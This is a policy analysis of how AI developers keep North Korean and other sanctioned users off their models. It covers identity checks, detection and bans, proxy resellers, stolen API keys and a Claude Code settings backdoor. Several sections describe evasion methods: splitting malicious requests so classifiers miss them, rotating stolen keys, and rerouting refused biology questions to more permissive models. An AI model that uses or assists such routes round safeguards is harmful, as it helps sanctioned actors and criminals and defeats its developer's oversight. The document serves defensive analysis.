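Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm users' identities and meet its legal and safety obligations, and that it does not train models on the data or copy the images from Persona's systems. These promises limit what Anthropic may do, but they can't prevent a breach at Persona. Checking fewer people protects users better. In the hypothetical above, a developer that checks only flagged users collects about a million sets of documents instead of a billion. But the people it does ask have little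 choice, since they lose their accounts if they refuse.

Privacy is another argument for good checks, because some people who cannot pass them honestly turn to document forgers, who may keep their photographs. But a developer cannot do much about this without abandoning the rules that lead those people to forgers.

Other users are honest but lack the right document. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs, and damaged or expired passports. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its list, so an Iranian who lives in Germany may be unable to use an Iranian passport but could use a German residence permit. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from "most countries" and does not mention residence permits among its examples.

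OpenAI's practice of leaving existing access in place reduces the harm to legitimate users without a standard ID, but it also lets a North Korean IT worker keep everything they need for routine programming. Anthropic's practice is harsher on both groups, which makes a working appeal more important. A reviewer could accept other evidence, such as a long record of ordinary use or an employer's confirmation, but North Korean workers have fabricated employment histories and references. The fairest arrangement is probably to let users without a standard ID keep a limited service while a person reviews their case.

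### The Russian passport complaints

On October 1, 2026, users in Russia began reporting that Anthropic had blocked their accounts and sent them letters that mentioned suspicious signals, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). The bans were unsurprising because Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia.

Later that month, Russians living in other countries also complained. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. The user uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check and immediately lost the account, two days after paying for a subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One published a letter in which Anthropic wrote that its systems had detected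 "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that its staff had reviewed them. Anthropic did not name the rule.

Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and region and does not mention nationality. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on October 29. A day later, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions.

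Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as proof that the user was based in Russia. Meduza's report that the bans affected people without a residence permit elsewhere fits this explanation. Alternatively, Anthropic may already have had other evidence against these users, such as an account created during a visit to Russia, and banned them once the passport added to it. In June, the help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban after verification. People who passed the check with a Russian passport would also have had little reason to post about it.

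Chinese users' experience makes it less likely that Anthropic simply bans people by nationality. China is also an unsupported region, yet EconoTimes reported that some people passed verification with Chinese passports and kept their accounts, while others passed and later lost theirs. Anthropic could still treat Chinese and North Korean users differently. Publishing how many flagged users pass with each country's documents would remove much of the doubt, but by November 12 Anthropic had not released even the total number of checks or account closures.

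A passport is poor evidence for a rule about where people live, because it establishes only citizenship, and millions of Russians live outside Russia. A residence permit, a local driving licence or a recent tax document would give Anthropic better evidence of whether a user is in a supported country.

A rule based on nationality would do even less against North Korea. A North Korean IT worker has no reason to show an AI developer their own passport when they can borrow a Ukrainian's or an American's. The rule would admit a North Korean who pays someone else to present theirs, but exclude a Russian programmer in New Zealand who honestly presents their own.

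## Detecting and banning accounts

Account monitoring continues after the one-time identity check for as long as the account is open, so it can catch a North Korean IT worker who passed the check with a borrowed passport and its owner's paid help. But the worker has to do something the AI developer can recognise as suspicious, and most of what these workers ask for is ordinary programming help.

### From a signal to a ban

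Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* briefly describes how the company's investigators work. An investigation can start with a lead from detection software, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the company's safeguards, and share some of the findings with governments and other companies.

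The easiest lead to find is a match with a known indicator. Security companies publish the email addresses, network addresses and domains that hackers used in earlier attacks, and a developer's software can compare each new account with those lists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages for hackers who appeared to serve Chinese intelligence. Matching can work before the user enters a prompt, but only if the user reuses an old address. Anthropic improved its software for storing and comparing indicators after it banned the North Korean IT workers in 2025.

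A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, can block a request for malicious code as soon as it arrives and flag the account for review. Users respond by splitting a job into pieces that look harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware author, but that the safeguards worked less consistently when the author spread the work over smaller sessions. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each prompt alone. IT workers are harder to catch this way because their requests, even taken together, are usually for building an ordinary website.

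Developers also compare accounts with one another. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection but used the same program with all of them. The program requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and Anthropic built a detector for that behaviour. Other links between accounts are weaker evidence. Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations connected through the same commercial privacy service, but unrelated customers of such a service can share an address too, and a developer that banned everyone using it would ban many of them.

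Investigators have to check these leads because most automated flags involve honest users. They also search for cases the software missed. Anthropic found a Chinese hacking campaign against Vietnamese targets through such a search. The hackers had used Claude over nine months and appear to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases.

A developer can often ban a user without knowing who they are. OpenAI closed the Korean-language hacking accounts described earlier without attributing them to North Korea, because writing code to steal passwords was reason enough. If an IT worker only fixes web pages, the developer usually needs evidence that the person works for a sanctioned state or is in an unsupported region before it can justify a ban.

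Sharing information matters because a ban covers only one company's service. Anthropic found a Kenyan political operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform. A public report by Anthropic also helped OpenAI recognise an influence operation as the work of someone it had banned the year before. In both cases, the user had already used a second developer's model before the companies made the connection.

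### Four accounts in October 2024

On October 22, 2024, hackers from the Contagious Interview campaign opened four accounts with Anthropic. The campaign's operators pose as recruiters and send software developers a coding test that contains malware. Anthropic reports that its automated systems immediately banned two of the accounts. The hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

The hackers had used network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which is presumably how the software recognised them. By the following year, at least, the hackers knew that investigators could detect such systems. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that the group follows security companies' research to see which of its own systems they have exposed. Even so, it makes only limited changes to them.

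They behaved the same way at Validin, a company that sells information about internet infrastructure. Within hours of a blog post about related North Korean activity, they registered several accounts there using Gmail addresses that investigators already associated with them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing*. Validin quickly blocked them. Investigators quoted in Daily Security Review's *North Korean Hackers Pose as Recruiters To Launch Global Cyberattacks* explain that the group's attacks keep succeeding, so replacing exposed systems may be more efficient than protecting them. Indicator matching should therefore work well against this group while the lists are current.

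The October 2024 bans are the clearest published case of a developer excluding North Korean hackers, who got no use out of any of the four accounts. But Anthropic's software caught only two of the four, and otherwise the exclusion depended on the hackers giving up. Anthropic wrote only that the bans had "potentially" kept Claude out of the campaign. The hackers went on to develop new malware, apparently with some model's help, and outside researchers counted more than 140 victims compromised in the campaign.

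Banning them so early also meant that Anthropic learned almost nothing about what they wanted. It had to guess from the campaign's earlier methods that they might have used Claude to improve their malware or write lures. If the same people had come back a week later from a clean address, Anthropic would have had no earlier conversations to compare with the new ones.

### The platform operator who came back

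In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that help it spread and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange, according to its September 2026 report.

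The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to several AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform passed their requests through computers in the United States and used a service that kept no record of what they typed. It sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

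Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no records. The bans may therefore have interrupted the operator's work for a few days without interrupting the customers' work.

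After the ban, Anthropic learned that the operator had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and had written a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude instead. Anthropic also saw research outputs from the chikungunya project, which suggested that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. But while Anthropic was learning this, Claude wrote much of the code for the changes and helped edit the research outputs.

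The operator had more reason to return than the Contagious Interview hackers. Scientists depended on the platform, and some wanted Claude in particular, whereas a hacker who needs help with malware can try another company. The operator also had a supply of identities, and the new accounts could not be recognized at sign-up by an old network address.

Anthropic also knew more about the platform operator than about the hackers, which may exaggerate the contrast. It recognised the operator's return because it had investigated the operator thoroughly, but it would have struggled to recognise hackers who had never typed anything. A developer is more likely to notice that a ban has failed if it knows a lot about the banned user.

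### What 3,000 and 832 banned accounts tell us

Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts, which amounts to one or two for each IT worker in MSMT's count. It does not say over what period it did so or how quickly the workers opened new ones.

Losing an email address can set a worker back more than losing a chatbot account, because the worker may have used the address to register with freelance sites, employers and AI developers. If those companies send login codes to the closed mailbox, the worker may lose several other accounts. If the email provider shared the addresses it closed, AI developers could also use them as indicators.

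Investigators sometimes find many such addresses at once. In October 2024, Microsoft came across a public repository where suspected North Korean workers had left their photographs, CVs, email accounts and network addresses, along with a record of their jobs and payments. Microsoft also found that the workers often reuse names and profiles, so one discovery can lead to others.

Microsoft uses a different method for workers already employed by its customers. Its software looks for weak signs, such as an employee who logs in from a Western country and then from China or Russia sooner than anyone could travel between them. The software ranks the suspects, analysts confirm which ones are probably North Korean, and Microsoft warns the employer. An AI developer could also warn the employer when a suspicious user has an account through the employer's licence, because banning the whole company would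 be unreasonable and the employer can check the user's identity much more easily than the developer can.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's largest published study of banned accounts, covers hackers of all nationalities. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, according to the fuller version, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The researchers classified each user's activity using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, then scored the user from 0 to 100 on the threat they posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

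In the study, the signs that investigators usually rely on were poor guides to risk. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and the number of techniques correlated no more strongly. The best single marker of risk was asking for help moving between computers inside a network the hacker had already entered. Only 54 users did this, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for techniques associated with high scores.

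The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Hackers may have started to use Claude for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of dangerous users may also have contributed to the rise.

The study also doesn't show how many hackers Anthropic misses, because the researchers chose these 832 accounts for having enough detail to analyse. The two Contagious Interview accounts fell outside the study period, and they would not have qualified anyway because they never sent a prompt and so left no techniques to record. An IT worker who builds websites would score close to zero. The study can help a developer decide which hackers to investigate first, but it is of little use for finding IT workers, the largest group of North Korean users.

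### How much access a ban takes away

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much access a user has lost. Suppose an account lasts D days on average before the developer bans it, and the user then needs R days to replace it. The user has access for D days out of every D + R, so the share of time with access is D/(D + R).

If a developer takes 60 days to detect a user, and the user needs three days to open another account, the user has access for 60 of every 63 days, or 95 percent of the time. If detection takes only two days, the user has access for two of every five days, or 40 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, because no developer publishes the time it takes to detect North Korean users (D) or the time they take to open another account (R).

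Published cases give only a rough idea of realistic values for D and R. The Chinese hackers who attacked Vietnam used Claude over nine months, or about 270 days. If R were three days, a user who lasted that long each time would have access 99 percent of the time. For the Contagious Interview accounts that Anthropic banned at once, D was practically zero. The virology platform's operator needed only "days" to return.

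Only the ratio of D to R affects the result, so doubling the replacement time helps as much as halving the detection time. A developer that needs 60 days to detect a user could still limit that user to having access 40 percent of the time if replacing the account took 90 days. Identity checks mainly increase R, and monitoring mainly reduces D. A developer with good monitoring but free, anonymous sign-up may accomplish less than one with mediocre monitoring and mediocre identity checks.

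A user can also keep several accounts. Suppose an IT worker has five, each available 40 percent of the time, and a ban on one does not affect the others. All five would be unavailable at once about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), so at least one would work about 92 percent of the time, even though the developer bans each one after two days.

Accounts are not independent if the developer can link them. If it can trace all five from any one of them, the first detection ends all of the worker's access, and five accounts give the developer five chances to make it. If each account is equally likely to attract attention on any day and would last two days on average by itself, the developer will detect the first of the five after an average of 0.4 days. If replacing them all takes three days, the worker has access only 12 percent of the time, which is less than with one account.

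| Illustrative case | Days before a ban | Days to replace | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, slow detection | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| One account, fast detection | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| One account, slow detection, difficult replacement | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Five accounts, banned separately | 2 each | 3 each | 92% |
| Five accounts, all banned at the first detection | 0.4 | 3 | 12% |

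In practice, developers link accounts less completely than this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. But developers now try to ban whole operations. Anthropic says it attributes the accounts behind such pools to an organisation instead of closing them one by one, and it removed 16 accounts together when it found two connected Iranian surveillance units.

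The model fits an IT worker best, because someone with a daily job needs AI nearly every day. A user with a single task may need it for only an hour. According to Anthropic, one customer of a Claude reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. Samples of malware that a Russian-speaking programmer had written with Claude appeared on a public scanning service within two hours of Claude generating the code. A ban after two days would have come too late in either case.

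Some users plan for bans. In OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), a case about Russian-speaking malware authors, the users opened accounts with temporary email addresses and made small improvements to their code in one-off sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Such users lose nothing when an account is closed, so a developer can deter them only at sign-up or by blocking the request itself.

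Losing an account also does less damage than it used to. Someone who relied on chat history would have to explain a project again from the beginning. But Anthropic found operations that kept their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, so a new account could take over the work immediately.

### Whether to watch or to ban

Banning a user also stops the developer from seeing what that user does next. After its investigation of suspected North Korean job fraud in June 2025, OpenAI argued that this visibility was valuable. It wrote that using AI at every step had probably made the users more efficient, but "it also increased their exposure". OpenAI could tell other companies and the authorities about each stage of the scheme.

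Other companies have learned from watching North Korean hackers. Investigators followed the Contagious Interview group's activity at Validin from March to June 2025 and learned how its members coordinated, managed their systems and chose victims, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Abusing Cyber Intel Platforms*, which reproduces part of their report. GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, describes its view of the group's projects as a source of "unique, real-time intelligence". It banned 131 accounts connected with North Korean malware in 2025. (That figure appears in Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses*, which confuses GitLab with its competitor GitHub.)

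These examples support watching accounts instead of banning them less strongly than they seem to. OpenAI and GitLab banned the users, and Validin blocked the accounts it recognised. A ban does not erase what a developer has already recorded, so most of the benefit OpenAI describes comes from keeping good records, not from leaving the account open. For the same reason, Anthropic treats some data retention as necessary for detecting biological misuse. The virology platform's operator had chosen a service without records for the opposite reason.

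Leaving the account open adds only information about what the user does from then on. That could be valuable if a hacker is about to reveal a new server or contact an accomplice. It is probably much less valuable if the user is an IT worker, because someone fixing web pages will do much the same work from week to week.

American developers also have a legal duty to stop serving North Koreans, with no general exception for companies that want to study them. A developer that doesn't yet know who a user is can investigate. Once it has concluded that the user works for North Korea, continued service begins to look wilful, and the company risks prosecution as well as a fine. If the FBI wants an account left open, the developer should get the government's written permission before agreeing.

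The harm in the meantime depends on the user. An IT worker earns an average of about $10,000 a month, so ten more days of access would add at most about $3,300, and less if the worker could manage without the model. A hacker can do far more damage. Anthropic reported that one criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, in about a month, and demanded as much as $500,000 from some victims. At that rate, watching the user for another ten days might have meant five or six more victims.

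Investigators still have a good reason to delay a ban briefly while they look for a user's other accounts. In the five-account example, banning each account separately after two days left the worker with access 92 percent of the time. If the developer waited ten days, found all five and closed them together, the worker would have access for ten days out of every 13, or 77 percent of the time, even though each account would last five times as long. This works only if the investigators find every account, because the worker can keep using any they miss while replacing the others.

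Users also learn from bans what to change. OpenAI found that scam centres usually try to restart after a disruption and alter some of their behaviour. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024 came back with far fewer of the AI-generated images that had been its most distinctive feature. Closing all of a user's accounts at once, rather than one at a time, gives the user only one chance to work out what the developer is looking for.

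When a developer suspects that a user is an IT worker, it makes sense to spend a few days tracing connected accounts before it is certain who the user is, and then ban them together. A hacker who is attacking someone should lose access immediately. Investigators can search their records for the hacker's other accounts afterwards, and warn the victims while there is still time to protect them.

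## Access through resellers, stolen keys and other people's accounts

A ban closes an account, but the person using it may not be its owner. Some users never sign up with the AI developer. They rent access from someone with thousands of accounts, steal it from a paying customer, or receive it from an employer along with a laptop, so the information the developer collected at sign-up describes someone else.

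These routes should suit North Korean teams, which already work under other people's names. But most of the evidence involves Chinese companies and ordinary criminals, so it is largely an inference that North Korea uses these routes too.

| Route | Whose account the developer sees | What links the route to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy service | One of the service's many accounts, often under a false name | Inference: many IT workers live in China, where such services have many customers |
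| Stolen API key | A legitimate customer's | Inference: North Korean hackers break into programmers' computers, which often hold keys |
| Cloud company or other partner | The partner's | Inference: a front company could become the partner's customer |
| Lent account | The lender's | Documented for freelance sites and payment companies, inferred for AI |
| Employer's licence | The employer's | Documented jobs under false names, but the use of the employer's AI tools is an inference |

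### Proxy services

If the developer bans one of the accounts in a proxy service's pool, the service switches to another, and the customer may not notice. Anthropic found that the operators of these services fill their pools by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from real customers.

The largest known users of these services are Chinese AI companies, which want Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026, an average of over 1.6 million a day. After Anthropic banned their first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, they quickly moved to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one proxy network can serve several competing companies.

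Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot in the same three months. If the accounts shared these evenly, each made about 46 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous, with just over 3,500 accounts producing nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 each. Even that rate would not prove that an account belonged to a proxy service, because a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day for one person.

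A proxy hides who the customer is, but the developer can usually still read the requests and apply its safeguards. Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills because of such safeguards.

### Users who reached Claude without knowing it

Moonshot and DeepSeek also silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Both companies collected exchanges with Claude for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected customers who used its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges of all kinds to DeepSeek during 14 days in July 2026.

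One of the DeepSeek customers was an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The operator's requests, which contained working credentials for a Russian government database, went to Claude instead of DeepSeek. In another case, a user who Anthropic believes is likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military asked Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and Moonshot sent the request to Claude.

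Neither user had tried to get round Anthropic's access controls. Anthropic refuses to serve Russia and China, but two of its competitors had bypassed that restriction by relaying customers' requests to Anthropic's models without telling the customers. But the relaying also exposed the users to Anthropic. If DeepSeek had answered the Russian operator with its own model, Anthropic would not have seen the credentials.

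### What the Chinese cases imply for North Korea

These cases, none of them North Korean, are relevant mainly because they show how much traffic proxy services can hide. If 3,100 North Korean IT workers, the top of MSMT's range, each sent 100 requests a day, they would send 310,000 in total, less than a fifth of the daily average from Alibaba's operators alone. The existing services could probably take on every North Korean IT worker without growing visibly, and a worker in Shenyang could presumably become a customer as easily as any Chinese programmer.

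The developer would also have trouble identifying that worker. Anthropic has built classifiers that detect attempts to extract a model's abilities through distillation, but a request to fix a web page looks nothing like such an attempt. The developer may be able to tell from the accounts in a pool that a proxy service is operating, but not who its customers are.

If the North Korean hackers known as TraderTraitor were still using their DeepSeek accounts through a coding tool in July 2026, DeepSeek may have relayed some of their requests to Claude without their knowledge. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means a developer cannot assume that people using a competitor's model have no access to its own.

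Some North Korean users need a lot of access. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google also found that hackers in general were seeking anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries and automated sign-ups. Such access would clearly be useful to APT45, but the number of prompts does not show how the group got its own.

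Proxy services also put their customers' privacy at risk, because many operators save the conversations and some sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts for training. Another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect transcripts itself. A North Korean weapons institute that used a proxy would risk letting a Chinese company read its questions. That risk matters much less to an IT worker who is fixing a web page.

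Customers may not get the model they pay for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model, then stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. Access controls probably contribute to these risks, because they push excluded users towards sellers they cannot check or sue.

### Free chatbots turned into APIs

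A reseller does not always need stolen cards or false identities, because many AI companies offer free chatbots. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined software that repackages this free access as an API that other programs can use. They call the practice freeloading when it breaks the free service's terms.

The researchers first collected 100 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. A project qualified if it took free answers from a company's website or app and supplied them through a separate API. Two researchers used 30 of the projects to agree on rules, then judged the other 70 independently. Their agreement scored 0.919 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They accepted 76 of the 100 projects and used their features to search GitHub for more.

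The final sample contained 513 projects that drew on 64 AI services. Just over half used DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. Ninety-three percent of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although earlier projects may have disappeared when the services changed. Ten projects received 89 percent of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

The researchers then traced 1,588 separate paths by which the projects obtained answers. In 83 percent of them, the software sent requests directly to the company's servers, imitating the official website or app. About 19 percent could choose or rotate between accounts, so someone with several accounts could use the free allowance of each. Rules alone had not prevented these practices, since 58 of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could find explicitly prohibited at least one of them.

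The study measures how much of this software exists, not how many people use it or how many requests it sends. It also leaves out access routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developers' own APIs, so it does not measure the size of the trade in premium models.

A North Korean IT worker who runs the software with their own account gains convenience but stays just as visible to the developer. If someone else runs it as a service, the developer sees that person's accounts instead. Such a service could suit an IT worker better than it would a hacker or a weapons scientist, because free models are often good enough for routine programming.

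### Stolen keys

An API key works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a model under the name of a customer who has passed every check. Anthropic lists three benefits for the thief: the thief can sell the key, the owner pays for the thief's use of the model, and the developer attributes that use to the owner.

Thieves find many keys that customers have left by mistake in public code, phone apps and websites. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist's software tested the keys and rotated between them, so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Criminals affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

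Another attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole one AI company's keys and then attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed, but the criminal used the stolen keys to continue attacking other targets.

Thieves also resell access in bulk, as Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) documents. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day. One victim's account made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. One reseller left a victim with almost $1 million in costs while selling its own customers unlimited access at a fraction of the normal price.

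Attackers can gain access to AI through a company that doesn't use it. In several incidents, they broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services that the company had never activated. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who did this and then asked the cloud provider for more computing capacity. The first signs of such a theft can look to the provider like an established customer expanding its business.

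North Korean hackers have plenty of opportunity to steal keys, because their Contagious Interview campaign targets software developers, whose computers often hold keys for the services they build with. But published evidence of the campaign's thefts does not show that the hackers used stolen keys to run a model. If they did, the model's developer would probably see the activity under the name of an American or European software company.

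### The attack through Claude Code settings

The November 16 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe by a group Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The finding is not evidence of access through resellers, stolen keys or other people's accounts, though it is easy to mistake for it. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) describe the group as only suspected to be North Korean.

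According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), the attackers posed as recruiters, using recognisably AI-generated profile pictures, and directed their targets to fake meeting pages. There they tried to persuade them to run a program that would supposedly fix a problem with the meeting. Once inside a company, the attackers entered its private code repositories and changed the settings for Claude Code. When a programmer then started Claude Code in an affected project, it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer.

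Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) confirms that the attackers broke into the companies first and then changed their Claude Code settings. Claude Code lets teams share settings that run commands automatically, so the attackers did not need to find a flaw in it. They did not need a Claude account either, and a country block or identity check at Anthropic would not have stopped them, because the companies' own programmers started Claude Code. The attackers abused their victims' tools, which is not evidence that they obtained free use of a model.

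A backdoor on a programmer's computer could also let the attackers steal API keys, but Google's finding does not show that they did. Google also reported that somebody had exploited a software flaw to take over other people's access to models, and that an automated system was attacking mostly French websites. It did not link either to North Korea.

### Partners that keep no content

Some companies offer access to models with zero data retention, meaning they do not store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But if investigators later suspect a customer, they have no conversations to search.

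Automatic filters can still block a dangerous request as it arrives. They help less when each request looks harmless and only the pattern is suspicious, as in the Korean-language hacking case. Comparing accounts to find such a pattern is much harder without stored conversations.

The covert platform for virologists that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 sent its customers' requests through such a service. Its developers were less careful with their own work and used Claude through resellers and false accounts that did not have this protection. Anthropic would have had much less to investigate if the developers had protected that work too.

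In a second biological case, Anthropic could read the content, a grant application on smallpox-related viruses, even though it was drafted through a reseller's account. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to network connections shared with a banned group of accounts. But from the account alone, the customers would have looked like one person with many interests.

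Large cloud companies usually know more about their customers than proxy services do, because they have contracts with them and bill them. This helps the AI developer only if the cloud company checks those customers properly and shares what it finds. A North Korean team with a front company in a permitted country might pass an ordinary business check, and the developer might never learn the front company's name.

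### Lent accounts

Lending an account takes less effort than lending an identity for each new check. The owner signs up, passes any verification and hands over the login details. Facilitators already do this for North Koreans on freelance sites and payment services. Someone doing what Oleksandr Didenko did could easily supply AI accounts too, though the published charges against him do not mention any.

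When someone lends an account to a North Korean worker, the developer may notice a sudden change in how the account is used, for example from occasional questions in Spanish to eight hours of programming a day in English. If the lender opened the account for the worker, there is no earlier use to compare against. Repeating the identity check may only confirm the lender's identity.

### An employer's licence

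The easiest way for a North Korean IT worker to get AI help with routine programming may well be to use an employer's coding assistant. The employer pays for it, expects the worker to use it heavily, and may provide a better model than the worker would choose to buy.

The claim that North Koreans use models this way is an inference. Prosecutors have documented the jobs and the laptops, and many software companies now give their programmers AI tools, so it would be surprising if no North Korean had used one. But neither the Chapman and Didenko prosecutions nor KnowBe4's account of the North Korean it hired documents a worker using an employer's AI licence.

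The figures Anthropic published in August 2025 are inconclusive because they come from accounts that it had identified as the North Korean workers' and banned. Someone who used only an employer's account would probably not appear in them. Employed workers may also have kept their own accounts to hide certain requests from their employers, such as requests for excuses to avoid a video call.

A client who hires a freelancer to add a chatbot to a website may hand over an API key for testing. If the freelancer is a North Korean IT worker, the client has given a sanctioned state access to a model without any theft. The worker could keep using the key after the job ends unless the client cancels it. This scenario is an inference from ordinary freelance practice.

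Access through an employer ends with the job if the employer closes the account. Until then, the employer could limit it by keeping new staff away from its strongest AI tools and most valuable keys, much as KnowBe4 restricts what new staff can reach on its systems. Requiring staff to use these tools only on a company laptop would help less, because workers who depend on a laptop farm already work through company laptops.

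### Protecting keys

Sugue reports that Google advises customers to limit each key to particular models and amounts of use, cap their spending, and search their code for exposed keys. Google also recommends strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and says companies should treat the unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident.

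Spending caps work much better against resellers than against individual users. If a company caps a key at $1,000 a day, a reseller who would have used $100,000 worth of access a day loses 99 percent of it. But an IT worker who uses the same key to fix web pages may cost the owner so little that nobody notices. Limiting the key to a weaker model would at least stop a thief from using the strongest ones.

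Replacing a stolen key may not end the theft. Anthropic found malware that kept collecting new login sessions from victims' computers after the victims had reset the old ones. In the intrusions Anthropic describes, attackers took keys from customers' systems and never broke into Anthropic's, so it depends on thousands of other companies to protect access to its models. Anthropic can watch for unusual use of a key, but customers can more easily tell whether their own staff sent the requests.

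### Making resellers and clouds know their customers

A developer could require authorised resellers and cloud partners to identify their customers, check who owns them and refuse those from sanctioned states. The US government proposed a rule on identifying cloud customers but appears never to have finalised it.

Knowing who the customer is matters most when a partner doesn't store conversations, because nobody can use them later to work out who the customer was. The partner could give each customer a permanent code and attach it to every request. The developer could then tell whether suspicious requests came from one customer or 50, and ask the partner to cut off only the customers responsible. The code would not need to contain the customer's name, so honest customers would lose little privacy.

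Even with such duties, a facilitator or front company could pass the partner's checks and then resell access, unless the partner also watched for resale. A customer's registered name may reveal little. MiniMax's shell company, for example, had no obvious connection to its owner. Unauthorised proxy services would ignore the rules, as they already ignore the developers' terms.

Stricter checks at authorised partners could still leave unauthorised resellers with fewer places to obtain accounts. These resellers would then have to rely more on false sign-ups and stolen keys, which developers and their customers have a better chance of detecting.

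### Closing whole networks

Anthropic now tries to close all the accounts in a proxy network together, which can cut off people it has never identified. If one of the network's customers were a North Korean IT worker, that worker would lose access too.

A ban may interrupt access only briefly. When a developer bans a single user, that user has to find a new identity and open another account. A proxy service does this for its customers. If it has a second pool of accounts ready, as the operators linked to Alibaba did, a customer may lose access for only minutes. The virologists' platform operator was back within days. A customer can also pay two services at once and switch whenever one fails.

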